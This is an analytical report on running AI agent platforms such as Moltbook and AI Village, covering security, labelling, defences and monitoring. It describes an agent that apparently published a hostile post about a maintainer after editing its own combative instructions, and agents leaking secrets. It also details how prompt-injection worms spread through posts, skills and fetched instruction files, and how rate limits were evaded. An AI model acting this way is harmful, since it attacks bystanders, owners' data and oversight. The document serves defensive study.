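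It isn't certain that the agent acted alone. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that it wrote the post without the owner's direction, 20% that the owner directed or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent at all. The post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, with actions at regular intervals day and night, which is some evidence for the first possibility. But Shambaugh was the target of the post, and the owner's story can't be verified. Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent could plausibly do this unprompted, but said an owner could just as easily tell it to. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is more sceptical, and argues that people are overhyping what such agents do.

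The result for Shambaugh was much the same in each case. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using AI-invented quotes attributed to him, and had to withdraw the article.

The case differs from AI Village mainly in who could respond. The email Pike received named the project behind it, Willison could trace every step in public logs, and the staff changed the rules within about a day. Rathbun had no such operator. GitHub hosted its account and blog and could have removed them afterwards, but it didn't run the agent and couldn't review posts in advance. Each model developer saw only part of the agent's activity, because the owner switched between several of them. The owner also said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, but a ban there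 wouldn't have helped Shambaugh.

The owner's instructions didn't prevent the attack either. The agent's personality file included an instruction not to be an asshole, under the heading "The Only Real Rule", but it also described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down. The agent could edit this file, and the owner didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. An operator should keep its rules on outreach where agents can't rewrite them.

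Controls based on recipients also don't cover attacks like this one. A blog post has no recipient, so neither a list of permitted recipients nor a daily limit on emails would have stopped it. AI Village's approval rule covers messages to people and posts on websites meant for humans, but its agents also publish their own websites. An operator should require approval before an agent publishes anything about a named private person, wherever it appears.

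### Labelling messages from agents

Labels let people complain to the right person, but they don't make a message welcome. Pike was furious about the email he received, even though it came from "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", linked to AI Village, and ended with a notice that the sender was an AI. The label also led some people to blame Anthropic, which had only trained the model. Willison saw comments from people outraged that Anthropic would send such an email.

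The operator's name should therefore come before the model's. A fundraising post from April 2026 on a bot section of the Effective Altruism Forum does this reasonably well. It opens by introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6 as part of a group of agents run by AI Digest, with a link. An email should also give a staff member's address and a way to stop messages from every agent on the platform, so that nobody has to ask one agent to pass on a complaint, as Abramov did. On a platform where the public creates agents, the label should include a code that lets the operator find the agent's owner.

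The notice in Pike's email also warned that conversations with the agent are public by default. The warning helps recipients decide whether to reply, but a bystander who writes back to complain hasn't agreed to appear in a public archive. The operator could leave outsiders' replies out of the public archive unless the senders consent.

Agents that label themselves as AI may have a harder time online. One of the agents that wrote to Schneier had instructions to turn $4.75 into $10 within 24 hours without claiming to be human to anyone who sincerely asked. It disclosed that it was an AI in everything it posted, and complained that websites refused it just as they refuse bots that hide. In 20 hours it hadn't failed any identity checks, because puzzles meant to exclude bots, suspicion of its network address and rules about new accounts had stopped it first. Owners have a reason to stop their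 agents from disclosing that they are AI if disclosure brings no benefit.

The other agent had surveyed sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites. Of 257 sites that required an application, eight had hidden or planted an instruction for bots, such as to answer a sum that a human would know to ignore. These traps mostly catch bots that follow instructions without question, and a more careful bot could get past them.

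The complaint is fair, but websites have good reasons for refusing declared bots. Labels let a site see who is writing, and the site may not want contributions from any AI. Matplotlib had such a policy, and its maintainers could hardly have applied it if every agent had posed as a person. A site that wants some AI contributions could offer declared bots a separate, slower queue, or a section of their own as the Effective Altruism Forum has done. Until such arrangements are common, sites will sometimes turn away labelled agents, so the operator should add the label on its own server, where neither the agent nor its owner can remove it.

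## Securing the platform and the messages between agents

An outbox, a no-contact list and an automatic label work only if nobody but the operator can change what is on the server. Security also matters more here than on a forum for people, where readers may believe a post that an intruder has rewritten but still have to decide to act on it. Each post an agent reads becomes part of its prompt, and language models can't reliably tell information from instructions, so anyone who can edit posts can try to give orders to thousands of agents at once.

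Some of these agents can also reach their owners' private data. In the site's first week, Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, noted that people were buying separate computers for OpenClaw but still connecting it to their private email. Willison calls the danger a "lethal trifecta". Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, lists its three parts: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three could read a hostile post, look up its owner's password and send it to the attacker.

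### What Moltbook left open

Moltbook kept its data in a database hosted by Supabase, and the website's code contained a key to it that any visitor could find. This is normal with Supabase, and harmless if the operator has set access rules (called row-level security) for which records each visitor can read or change. Moltbook hadn't set them. Wiz found the key within minutes of browsing the site and could then use the database like an administrator, with access to about 4.75 million records.

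| What was in the database | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|
| Login tokens for about 1.5 million agents | Post and send messages as any of them |
| Claim tokens and verification codes | Take over agents that their owners hadn't claimed yet |
| About 35,000 email addresses | Contact or identify the people behind them |
| 4,060 private conversations between agents | Read them, including OpenAI keys that some agents had shared |
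| Every public post | Rewrite it |

Wiz proved the last point by changing the text of a live post. Jameson O'Reilly, a security specialist who independently found the same vulnerability, described a less obvious attack in Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*. An intruder could post under an agent's name, and the agent might later read the post, mistake it for its own, and follow it. AI Village's memory files have a similar weakness.

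Wiz reports no misuse by anyone else, but says the open write access casts doubt on the posts, votes and scores from that period. This also affects research, since several datasets cover Moltbook's first days.

News reports give different figures for the email addresses, probably because they count different lists. A Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026) reports more than 6,000 owners' addresses, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* reports 30,000 addresses in total. Wiz found 29,631 on a waiting list for a planned developer product. Adding the 6,000 owners' addresses gives roughly the 35,000 in Wiz's headline. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's *Moltbook AI Social Network Hit by Major Security Breach and Scams* page mentions over 25,000 accounts, which matches none of these figures.

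### Four fixes in about three hours

Wiz's timeline covers a Saturday night, 31 January 2026, and the first hour of the next day.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:48 | Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer through a private message on X |
| 22:06 | Wiz reported the missing access rules |
| 23:29 | First fix: Moltbook closed the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 00:13 | Second fix: it closed private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
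| 00:31 | Wiz found that it could still change posts |
| 00:44 | Third fix: Moltbook blocked the changes |
| 00:50 | Wiz found more open tables, including the waiting list |
| 01:00 | Fourth fix: Moltbook closed these too |

Moltbook finished its fixes in three hours and 12 minutes, which is quick for a tiny company, but it made them in a bad order. For 75 minutes after the first fix, anyone could still rewrite posts, which was the most dangerous thing an intruder could do. Moltbook also kept closing only what Wiz had just pointed out. Shutting off all outside access at once and then reopening one table at a time would have been safer. Before launch, an operator can catch this kind of mistake by trying to read and change every table from a browser with no account.

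Matt Schlicht, Moltbook's creator, said that AI had written all of the site's code. Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak called the security hole a classic result of building software that way, although the fix was a well-known setting that any experienced reviewer would have checked.

Closing a database doesn't cancel tokens that someone has already copied. The trade publication Reworked reported that Moltbook went offline briefly and reset every agent's key. Wiz's timeline doesn't include a reset, and O'Reilly told Gizmodo he assumed there hadn't been one, so it isn't clear when or whether it happened. O'Reilly also said a reset would be hard because it would lock out every agent, and Moltbook could send new keys only to owners whose contact details it had. If the Reuters figure is right, Moltbook had email addresses for only about a third of its 17,000 owners. An operator should collect working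 contact details for every owner at registration so that it can send new keys and notify owners of a breach.

### How hostile instructions spread

Fixing the database doesn't stop strangers from writing to agents, because a public forum is meant to allow that. Hostile instructions can reach an agent through a post, a file it fetches regularly, or another agent.

Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes a Moltbook account that published an emotional story to attract other agents and put instructions to transfer cryptocurrency in its other posts. Some agents recognised the scheme and warned others in the comments. The researchers couldn't confirm that any agent had sent money.

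They later tested how many agents a post could reach. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes the experiment, which used only features open to any account:

1. The researchers wrote a post with a link to a website they controlled. It brought in a few visits before spam buried it.
2. They copied Moltbook's feed of new posts to their own server and had test agents read it, using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. The agents largely ignored crude prompt injections and spam, but they responded to posts that looked like interesting reports.
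3. The researchers then published varied posts from several accounts on the real site, each with the link, and used the accounts to upvote them.
4. Their website recorded the internet address of each visitor.

In less than a week, more than 1,000 different addresses made over 1,600 visits. They came from more than 70 countries, with 468 in the United States.

This is good evidence that the posts reached agents, but weaker evidence that posts can control them. An agent that follows a link while browsing may be doing just what its owner wants, and the researchers deliberately asked for nothing more. Counting addresses also doesn't give an exact count of agents, since several agents can share an address and a person or an ordinary web crawler could have opened the link. On the other hand, each post stayed visible for only five to ten minutes, so many active agents probably never saw one.

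Moltbook's limits didn't stop the experiment. A new account could post once every two hours, later once every 30 minutes, and the site suspended accounts that repeated themselves. But the posting limits applied to each account separately, so the researchers used more accounts, and they varied the wording to avoid suspension. Limits per owner would have been harder to get around.

#### From one agent to the next

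Zenity Labs also saw other agents publish their own versions of the researchers' posts. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a much more dangerous kind of copying on a private network of OpenClaw agents. A hostile message causes an agent to add text to the file of standing instructions it reads at the start of every session. The agent then carries out the attacker's instructions in each new session and passes them on to agents it meets.

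Across 2,250 trials with five models, all three stages succeeded 63% of the time. The rate was 82% when the instructions came in a skill, an add-on package that gives an OpenClaw agent new abilities. Skills can be a risk outside the laboratory too. Nolan cites a report of 14 fake ones that appeared within days on ClawHub, the site where people share them.

Zhang and colleagues followed each chain of infections for up to five steps. Chains that used skills lasted 4.8 steps on average, but chains that used direct messages lasted 3.0, because agents made the instructions vaguer when they reworded them. Repeated rewriting also destroyed facts in the BuzzFeed experiment described earlier, but here the loss is useful because it limits the spread. The tests used OpenClaw's default settings and models from early 2026 or before, so the rates may be lower for newer models.

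#### From files that agents fetch again

Willison noted in January that Moltbook's joining instructions included a check-in every four hours, when the agent was to fetch a file from Moltbook and follow the instructions in it. Zenity Labs later found an interval of 30 minutes.

An attacker who controlled this file wouldn't need to trick the agents, because they are already set up to follow it. If their check-ins are spread evenly, a hostile version that stayed up for half an hour would reach about an eighth of the agents on a four-hour schedule and all of those on a 30-minute schedule. Wiz doesn't report that the open database gave access to the file. But control of it can also change hands legally, and when Meta bought Moltbook, it presumably gained the power to instruct every agent that still checks in.

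### Defences and who can apply them

The operator of a hosted platform can itself apply nearly all the defences below, but on a forum for connected agents, many of them are up to the agents' owners.

| Defence | What the forum's operator controls | What only the owner controls | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating content from instructions | Delivering posts in a fixed format that marks them as other people's words | Whether the agent treats them that way | Cheap, but unreliable |
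| Least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs) | What an agent's key allows on the forum | Which tools, files and accounts the agent can use | Less useful agents, or time spent on approvals |
| Short-lived credentials | Keys to the forum | Keys to email, AI models and other services | Agents that fail to renew lose access |
| Scanning for leaked secrets | Posts and messages on the forum | Anything the agent sends elsewhere | False alarms and less privacy |
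| Fixed versions of instruction files | Publishing numbered, signed versions | Whether the agent accepts changes automatically | Useful updates arrive late |
| Isolation from private data | Almost nothing | The machine and accounts the agent uses | The agent knows less about its owner |

#### Written rules

The easiest way to separate content from instructions is to tell the agent that posts are data. Zhang and colleagues tested rules that OpenClaw users had published, using four of the models in their study. Without any rules, the attack succeeded 65% of the time. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55%, and a rule that outside content is never an instruction reduced it to 53%. The strictest rules, which also forbade agents to change their own instruction files at a stranger's request, brought it down to 37%. These rules failed mostly because the agent found both the rule and the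 attacker's text in the same trusted file and followed the more specific of the two.

Even the improvement to 37% may do little to stop an outbreak. Zhang and colleagues use a standard model of epidemics, in which each infected agent contacts *k* others per round, each contact succeeds with probability *s*, and owners clean up a share *g* of infected agents per round. The share of agents infected in the long run is

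*I* = 1 − ln(1/(1 − *g*)) / ln(1 + *k* × *s*)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table applies it to the success rates with no written rules and with the strictest ones.

| Contacts per round | Written rules | Infected if owners clean up 5% per round | Infected if owners clean up 50% per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None (*s* = 0.65) | 96% | 52% |
| 5 | Strictest (*s* = 0.37) | 95% | 34% |
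| 1 | None (*s* = 0.65) | 90% | 0% |
| 1 | Strictest (*s* = 0.37) | 84% | 0% |

With five contacts and slow cleaning, the strictest rules barely change the outcome, because an agent that resists one message soon gets another. Fast cleaning helps much more, especially if agents have few contacts. A forum operator can influence both by limiting how many strangers can message an agent and suspending accounts that spread hostile text, though only owners can clean their own machines. The model assumes that all agents are equally connected and vulnerable, so the comparisons are more trustworthy than the percentages.

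Agents can also break rules about keeping secrets. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports a simulation in which agents were explicitly told to leave out sensitive details. In an extreme case, after reading posts that made disclosure seem normal, an agent revealed such details in 27 of the 29 things it wrote.

#### Least privilege and sandboxes

OpenClaw's own controls work better because they don't depend on the model's judgement. Zhang and colleagues first limited the commands that agents could run on their owners' computers. This stopped the attacker's commands completely, but the hostile text still got into the instruction file in 75% of trials, down from 79%. Agents also passed it on nearly as often as before, so an owner would see nothing wrong while the agent infected others.

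They then ran the agents' tools in a sandbox, a sealed container that the software discards after each session. The success rate fell to zero because changes made in the sandbox never reached the real instruction file. That result applies to attacks that need to persist between sessions, but a sandboxed agent that can read its owner's email could still reveal some of it in a single reply.

Few owners seem to use these controls. Zhang and colleagues looked at OpenClaw settings published on GitHub. None of the 36 backup files or 14 active deployments had the sandbox on, although 29 of the backups required a login. A login keeps strangers from connecting to the agent but doesn't protect it from hostile posts it reads. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but OpenClaw's documentation says owners have to turn the sandbox on themselves. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, also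 warns that the software has limited built-in security and that users should be ready to add their own.

Convenience is part of the reason. One user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving the agent's commands, and went back to an older version. A sandbox takes less attention once it is running, but the agent can't make lasting changes to the owner's files unless the owner makes exceptions.

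#### Credentials and leaked secrets

If a key expires after an hour, a stolen copy soon stops working. On Moltbook, this would have ended the danger an hour after the last fix, without a mass reset. It wouldn't have protected agents while the database was open, because an intruder could have kept copying new keys. The agent needs another secret to renew its key, so the operator should store only a scrambled form of that secret, which can confirm a match but can't be used to log in. Expiring keys also make the software more complicated, and some agents will lose access to the platform when a renewal fails.

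Agents also give secrets away without any break-in. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the site's first 12 days and used software to remove personal information. The software found API keys, passwords and the recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets, all on pages that search engines could index. It masked something in 0.47% of the text fields, but that figure includes ordinary personal details, so the share with real credentials is smaller.

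An operator can scan each post for secrets, such as API keys and passwords, before publishing it. Deleting the post afterwards isn't enough, because someone may already have copied it. If the scan finds a secret, the operator should hold the post, tell the owner which secret to replace, and keep it out of its own logs. API keys are fairly easy to detect because many have a recognisable format. Passwords are harder because they have no standard format, so a strict filter will block harmless posts and a loose one will miss real passwords.

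Private messages need the same check, since some agents shared OpenAI keys in them. Encryption that only the two agents could undo would have protected their conversations when Moltbook's database was open, but it would also prevent the operator from scanning for secrets or hostile instructions. The operator of an agent platform should probably keep the ability to scan messages, but delete old ones and limit which staff can read the rest.

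#### Fixed versions of instruction files

When an agent follows instructions hosted on a website, those instructions can change without its owner noticing. ClawHub's *Molt Skills* (2026), an automated review of a skill for joining Moltbook, therefore recommends that the owner save a reviewed copy for the agent to follow. The agent then won't get improvements, including security fixes, until the owner reviews the new version.

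Software can at least alert the owner when a file changes. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) describes a small company's scanner that compares instruction files with known good copies and checks new or changed ones for suspicious content. In a test, it caught all ten hostile files the company had written and planted, and wrongly flagged 3 of 116 real files. The company based the hostile files on attacks it already knew about, so the scanner would probably do worse against new ones.

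The operator can help by numbering each version of the file that agents read and signing it with a cryptographic key kept off the web server. If the agents' software checks the signature, an intruder who takes over the website can't produce a file that the agents will accept. The file is safer still if it contains only information, such as posting limits, and no commands.

#### Keeping public posts away from private data

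Isolation is the most dependable defence because it still works when the agent acts on a hostile post. The owner runs a separate agent for the forum, with its own accounts and no access to private files. OpenClaw's documentation suggests a less strict version, in which a "reader agent" without tools summarises untrusted content for the main agent. This requires an extra model call, and the summary loses some detail and can still contain a hostile instruction.

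A fully isolated agent can't draw on what it knows about its owner, which removes much of the appeal of bringing a personal agent to a forum. This is less of a problem on hosted platforms, because an attacker who hijacks an agent there can steal little from its owner beyond what the owner has told it.

The operator of a forum for connected agents can still influence how owners set up their agents, because it writes the joining instructions and most owners will probably follow them unchanged. According to ClawHub's review, Moltbook's instructions suggested the agent's memory as one place to save its key and asked for regular check-ins with no approval step. An operator could instead ask owners to create a separate agent in a sandbox, store the key outside its memory, and connect no private accounts.

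## Monitoring what the agents do

Some attacks and mistakes will get past any defences, and staff can work out what happened and why only if the platform kept the right records at the time. Posts, comments and votes are the easiest records to keep, but they leave out most of the causes of an agent's behaviour.

### What to record

| Record | What staff can learn from it | Can the operator get it for connected agents? |
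|---|---|---|
| Messages and votes, including deleted ones, with exact times | What agents told each other, and who voted for what | Yes |
| Actions and their results | Whether an agent did what it reported doing | Only for actions on the platform |
| Every version of an agent's memory | When a false belief first appeared | No |
| Instructions from people, with sender and time | Whether a person asked for the behaviour | Only if the owner reports them |
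| Model version and scaffold version | Whether a technical change came first | Only as the owner's claim |
| The platform's own instructions to agents | Whether the operator caused the change | Yes |
| The owner behind each agent | Which agents aren't independent of each other | As far as the checks at registration allow |

When monitoring agents, it is easy to overlook the effect of the platform's own instructions. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 days of Moltbook and used 41 archived web pages to reconstruct six changes to the files that its agents follow. It traced three large shifts in activity to these changes. For example, daily posts halved after the site redesigned its check-in file at the start of March. Someone who tracked only the number of posts might have concluded that the agents were losing interest.

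The operator of a hosted platform should store the full prompt for each turn so that staff can test a suspected cause of an agent's behavior. For example, they can run the same turn twenty times with the owner's instruction and twenty times without it, and compare the results. This works only while the original model is still available. The logs also need to be on a server that the agents can't write to.

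### Why a post doesn't show who caused it

Readers of Moltbook can't see the SOUL.md file or other instructions that owners give their agents. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), these files can set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules. Some owners probably use them to direct their agents precisely, while others give them a lot of freedom.

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that no detector can always tell whether an agent wrote a post by itself or on its owner's instructions. An observer can see only the post's text, time, community, votes and replies. If an agent could have produced the post by itself, its owner could also have told it to write about that topic, in that style, at about that time. The visible evidence fits both explanations, and observers can't see the owner's private instructions, which would settle the question.

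Nobody can be certain whether an agent wrote a particular post on its own or on a person's instruction, but one explanation can be much likelier than the other. Zerhoudi and colleagues accept that timing can provide some evidence. If an agent reacts to a news event faster than a person could have typed an instruction, it probably acted alone, but a slow reaction doesn't show whether a person was involved. They also note that platforms could partly solve the problem by disclosing agents' prompts.

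Owners can also influence what their agents post without asking them to. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' accounts on X. Agents resembled their owners on 37 of 43 features, such as topics, mood and use of capital letters, although the correlations were weak, at 0.17 or less. The resemblance also appeared in agents without a public description. Luo and colleagues think that agents pick up these traits while working for their owners, but some of the agents without a public description may have had private instructions that the researchers couldn't see.

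A record of human control would therefore be more useful if it showed whether the owner dictated the post, chose the topic, or gave no instruction that day. A yes-or-no record would not capture these differences.

### The "Moltbook Illusion" study

The best-known attempt to separate human-driven from autonomous posting is by Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*. OpenClaw agents check in on a schedule, so Li reasoned that an agent left alone should post at regular intervals, while one that a person keeps prompting should not. The measure is the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an agent's posts:

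*CoV* = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Li counted agents with values below 0.5 as autonomous and those with values above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. The remaining agents, 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify.

The method has a serious weakness, because an agent can check in regularly without posting regularly. If an agent checks in on a perfect schedule and posts with probability *p* each time, its *CoV* is √(1 − *p*), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its check-ins. If it posts every half hour but its owner's computer is off for half of each day, its *CoV* is 2.4, which puts it in Li's most irregular class even though nobody prompted it. The method can also count an agent as autonomous when its owner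 told it once to promote a cryptocurrency and then left it to post on schedule.

Li had no posts of known origin, so the main check relied on the shutdown that followed the security breach. Owners had to reconnect their agents after the shutdown, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. Li takes this as a sign that human-operated agents returned first. But elsewhere Li describes scheduled agents returning before their owners did, and reports an autonomous share of 47.9% for the first few days.

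The shutdown is also in doubt. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are 68 hours apart. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) counted 7,899 posts on 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline.

Li's most quoted conclusion is that none of six viral phenomena, including talk of AI consciousness and a lobster-themed religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent. The timing method could classify only four of the six first posters. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ = 0.51). The timing evidence therefore adds little support for the idea that people started these trends, though they may well have.

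Luo and colleagues applied Li's threshold to their own sample and flagged 2,142 agents as human-influenced. That is only 20.1% of the sample, but 51% of the just under 4,200 agents that had enough posts for the calculation. The two studies therefore found nearly the same share of agents posting irregularly, but they don't establish how many of those agents people were controlling. An operator could find out by asking some owners to log each time they prompt their agents, then checking whether the method flags those agents.

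### How much there is to review

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested AgentWorm, analysed 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from nine days on Moltbook in *Agents in the Wild*. That is about 53,700 items a day. At an assumed 30 seconds each, reading one day's items would take 447 hours, or 56 eight-hour shifts.

The true load was higher, because this dataset is incomplete. *Form Without Function* reports 2.2 million comments on the busiest day in early February, which would have taken about 2,300 shifts. Activity has fallen since then, but Garcia and co-authors still found roughly 10,000 new posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day in early October.

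Human review also usually comes too late to stop other agents from reacting. In Zhang and colleagues' data, fewer than half the posts got any comments, but for those that did, the median wait for the first one was 16 seconds. On those posts, a reviewer who started reading immediately and took 30 seconds would usually finish after the first agent had replied. In two other datasets, the medians were 34 and 55 seconds, which still leaves little time for review. Human review can find patterns and guide corrections, but only software can check every post before other agents see it.

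Grouping identical texts saves a lot of work. In the same data, 51.2% of comments and about a fifth of posts were duplicates. If reviewers read each repeated text only once, about 31,000 items a day would remain, plus one copy of each repeated text, which is still about 32 shifts of work.

### Sampling and AI reviewers

A random sample can reveal a problem without anyone reading everything. If a share *p* of items show some behaviour, the sample needed to find at least one example with probability *c* is

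*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

| How common the behaviour is | Sample for a 95% chance of finding it | Reading time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 items | 299 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 items | 2,995 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 items | 29,956 | 250 hours |

For a behaviour present in 1 in 1,000 items, the operator therefore needs to read about 3,000 items. Over a week, that is about 428 a day, which one person could read in under four hours each day. A 99% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once would take 4,603 items.

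These figures assume that reviewers recognise the behaviour whenever they see it. If they notice only half the cases, the sample has to double. Measuring how often a behaviour occurs also takes a much larger sample than finding one case. A sample of 2,995 would contain about three examples, too few to tell whether the problem is growing. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its true value would take about 96,000 items.

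A random sample of items also comes largely from the busiest accounts. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February. So the operator should also pick some agents at random and read a stretch of each one's activity.

Risk-based sampling directs reviewers to items that are more likely to matter, such as posts from new accounts, sudden bursts of activity, or attempts to contact outsiders. It finds known problems faster than random sampling, but it misses any that nobody thought to look for. It also can't show how common a problem is across the platform, so reviewers should always spend some of their time on random items.

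AI reviewers can read everything, but most of what they flag may be harmless. Suppose 1 in 1,000 items is harmful, and an AI reviewer catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. On a day with 53,700 items, it would flag 48 harmful items and 536 harmless ones. People could check all 584 in about five hours, but only one flag in twelve would be correct. People who see that many false alarms may start to skim.

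| Method | Human time per day in these examples | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Full human review | 447 hours | Little within a single item, but it comes too late |
| Random sampling | Under 4 hours, for a behaviour in 1 in 1,000 items | Rarer behaviours |
| Risk-based sampling | As much as the operator chooses | Problems that nobody anticipated |
| AI reviewers, with people checking the flags | About 5 hours | Whatever the model fails to recognise, or is tricked into passing |

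Operators should check an AI reviewer's accuracy. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own tests, it revised its AI monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested the monitor on cases people had already identified. AISI still treats the resulting counts as minimums. Frontier models in general are becoming harder to monitor, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

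The most practical way to monitor a large platform is to have an AI reviewer read everything and have people check both the items it flags and a small random sample of the items it passes. Checking that sample is the only way to estimate what the AI reviewer misses.

### Few agents can still be too many to watch

AI Village should be much easier to monitor than Moltbook. It has a few dozen agents at most, the staff control all of them, and the public can read the logs. In 2025, the staff typically sent the agents only one to four steering messages a week after the opening one, so they can easily check whether one of those messages prompted a given action. Even so, the staff say that much of what happens goes unnoticed.

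The agents' working hours help to explain this. Watching 27 agents in real time, each running eight hours a day, would take 27 eight-hour shifts a day. Reading Moltbook's nine-day dataset at the rate it came in would take only a little over twice as many, though Moltbook had many times more agents. An agent with a computer produces a stream of clicks, files and web pages, any of which could matter.

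Public logs let more people see what the agents do, but they mostly help after something has gone wrong. Willison, for example, used them to trace the email to Rob Pike after the agent had sent it. An operator of a small society should set alerts for the few actions that affect outsiders, such as sending a message or publishing a page, and review a sample of the rest.

### Measures of the whole population

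Population-level measures, which describe the society as a whole, can reveal problems that are not visible in any single item. One post that mints a cryptocurrency token looks like ordinary spam, but Zhang and colleagues found the identical post 2,411 times under 136 agent names.

**Coordinated accounts.** Zhang and colleagues looked for four signs of coordination: identical texts, numbered names, activity in the same ten-minute periods, and agents that replied to themselves. They found at least one sign in 3,734 agents, or 13.7%. This is too little evidence for their suggestion that nearly one in seven agents belonged to a coordinated campaign. The 1,183 agents that replied to themselves weren't coordinating with anyone by doing so, and without this sign the share could be as low as 9.4%. Unrelated agents can also copy a popular text, and only 20 agents showed three or more signs. But the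 count could also miss coordinated agents, because a careful owner would avoid all four signs. The operator can detect coordination better than outside researchers because it can also compare owners, login keys and network addresses.

**Reciprocity** is the share of links between agents that go both ways, meaning that each agent has replied to the other at some point. Zhang and colleagues found a rate of 4.1%, and other Moltbook studies found between 1% and 3.3%. Some of the difference comes from missing data, because a link counts as reciprocal only if the dataset includes a comment in each direction. All of these rates are far below the 22% to 60% that *Form Without Function* gives for human platforms, so a large number of comments is poor evidence that agents are having conversations. A small group with unusually high reciprocity is worth an operator's attention, since its members may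 be trading comments to seem popular.

**Concentration of votes.** Price and colleagues found that the top 1% of accounts received 97.0% of upvotes. One post had 886,840 upvotes, about seven times the number of agents that posted or commented in Moltbook's busiest week. Accounts that didn't post or comment may have voted, or someone may have exploited the voting system, since one agent had published working code for attacking it. Outsiders can't tell which happened because they see only the totals. An operator that records who cast each vote can check, and can exclude suspicious votes from its rankings.

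**Daily rhythms.** Moltbook's activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. Price and colleagues found 54.8% of posts within six hours of the day, compared with 25% if posts were spread evenly. Luo and colleagues describe posting as nearly round-the-clock, with an evenness score of 0.984 out of 1, but a score that high is possible even if six hours contain 40% of the posts. Zhang and colleagues take the rhythm as a sign that people were actively running most agents. It could also reflect when owners switch their computers on. In either case the rhythm follows human schedules, but it doesn't show who wrote the posts.

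No single value of these measures reliably indicates a problem. The operator should record them from the first day and investigate sudden changes, first checking whether its own changes to the system caused them.

### Why datasets of the same site disagree

Estimates of Moltbook's size vary enormously, even for almost the same dates.

| Dataset | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Agents counted |
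|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | 28 January to 8 February | 20,040 | 192,410 | 15,083 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January to 5 February | 137,485 | 345,580 | 27,269 |
| Li | 27 January to 10 February | 226,938 | 447,043 | 55,932 |
| Brach and colleagues | 27 January to 7 February | 232,000 | 2.2 million | 34,905 that posted |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues, *Behind the Prompt* | 28 January to 8 February | 370,737 | 3.9 million | 46,872 |
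| Zerhoudi and colleagues, *Form Without Function* | 27 January to 9 March | 1.3 million | 6.7 million | 120,811 that posted |
| Garcia and co-authors | 27 January to 6 October | 4.2 million | 19.6 million | 184,909 |

The first and fifth rows cover the same 12 days, but one dataset has more than 18 times as many posts as the other. Even the larger dataset is far from complete, since *Behind the Prompt* reports that the site had about 717,500 posts at the time.

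The researchers collected their data through Moltbook's public interface or used archives that others had built this way. The interface returned at most 100 comments per request, so a program that made only one request per post missed most of a long discussion. Price and colleagues also collected only direct replies to posts, and their program may have missed posts during busy periods. The datasets also differ because of deliberate choices, such as leaving out spam. Posts that the site deleted before a program could collect them are missing too.

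None of these datasets counts registered agents, most of which never post. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) quotes Moltbook's own figure of 2.6 million registered agents on 12 February, but its dataset from eight days earlier has only 122,438 posts.

These gaps affect findings as well as totals. For example, a dataset that truncates popular discussions will understate how often agents reply to each other. An operator has the complete record and could settle most of these questions by publishing weekly counts of registered agents, active agents and distinct owners, along with its definitions and the number of items it deleted.

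### Releasing logs to researchers

Outside researchers found much of what is publicly known about Moltbook, so operators have good reason to share their logs. But those logs also contain information about people. Luo and colleagues found that 34.6% of the agents they studied had revealed sensitive personal information about their owners, such as details of their jobs, health or money. The researchers could also match agents to named accounts on X.

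Masking secrets and personal details, as Brach and colleagues did, isn't enough to prevent this. They kept the agents' names so that researchers could follow who wrote what, and they describe the result as "privacy-reduced but not guaranteed anonymous". Replacing the names with codes would help only a little, because anyone could search for a post's text on the public site and find its author.

The operator could instead release logs at two levels. Anyone could download the public posts, with secrets and personal details masked. Researchers whose applications are approved could study the agents' instructions, memory changes and votes on the operator's own servers, under an agreement not to identify anyone. A random code for each owner would let them see which agents share an owner without revealing who the owner is. The operator should leave out private messages unless the owners agree. When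 owners register an agent, the operator should tell them how it shares the logs.

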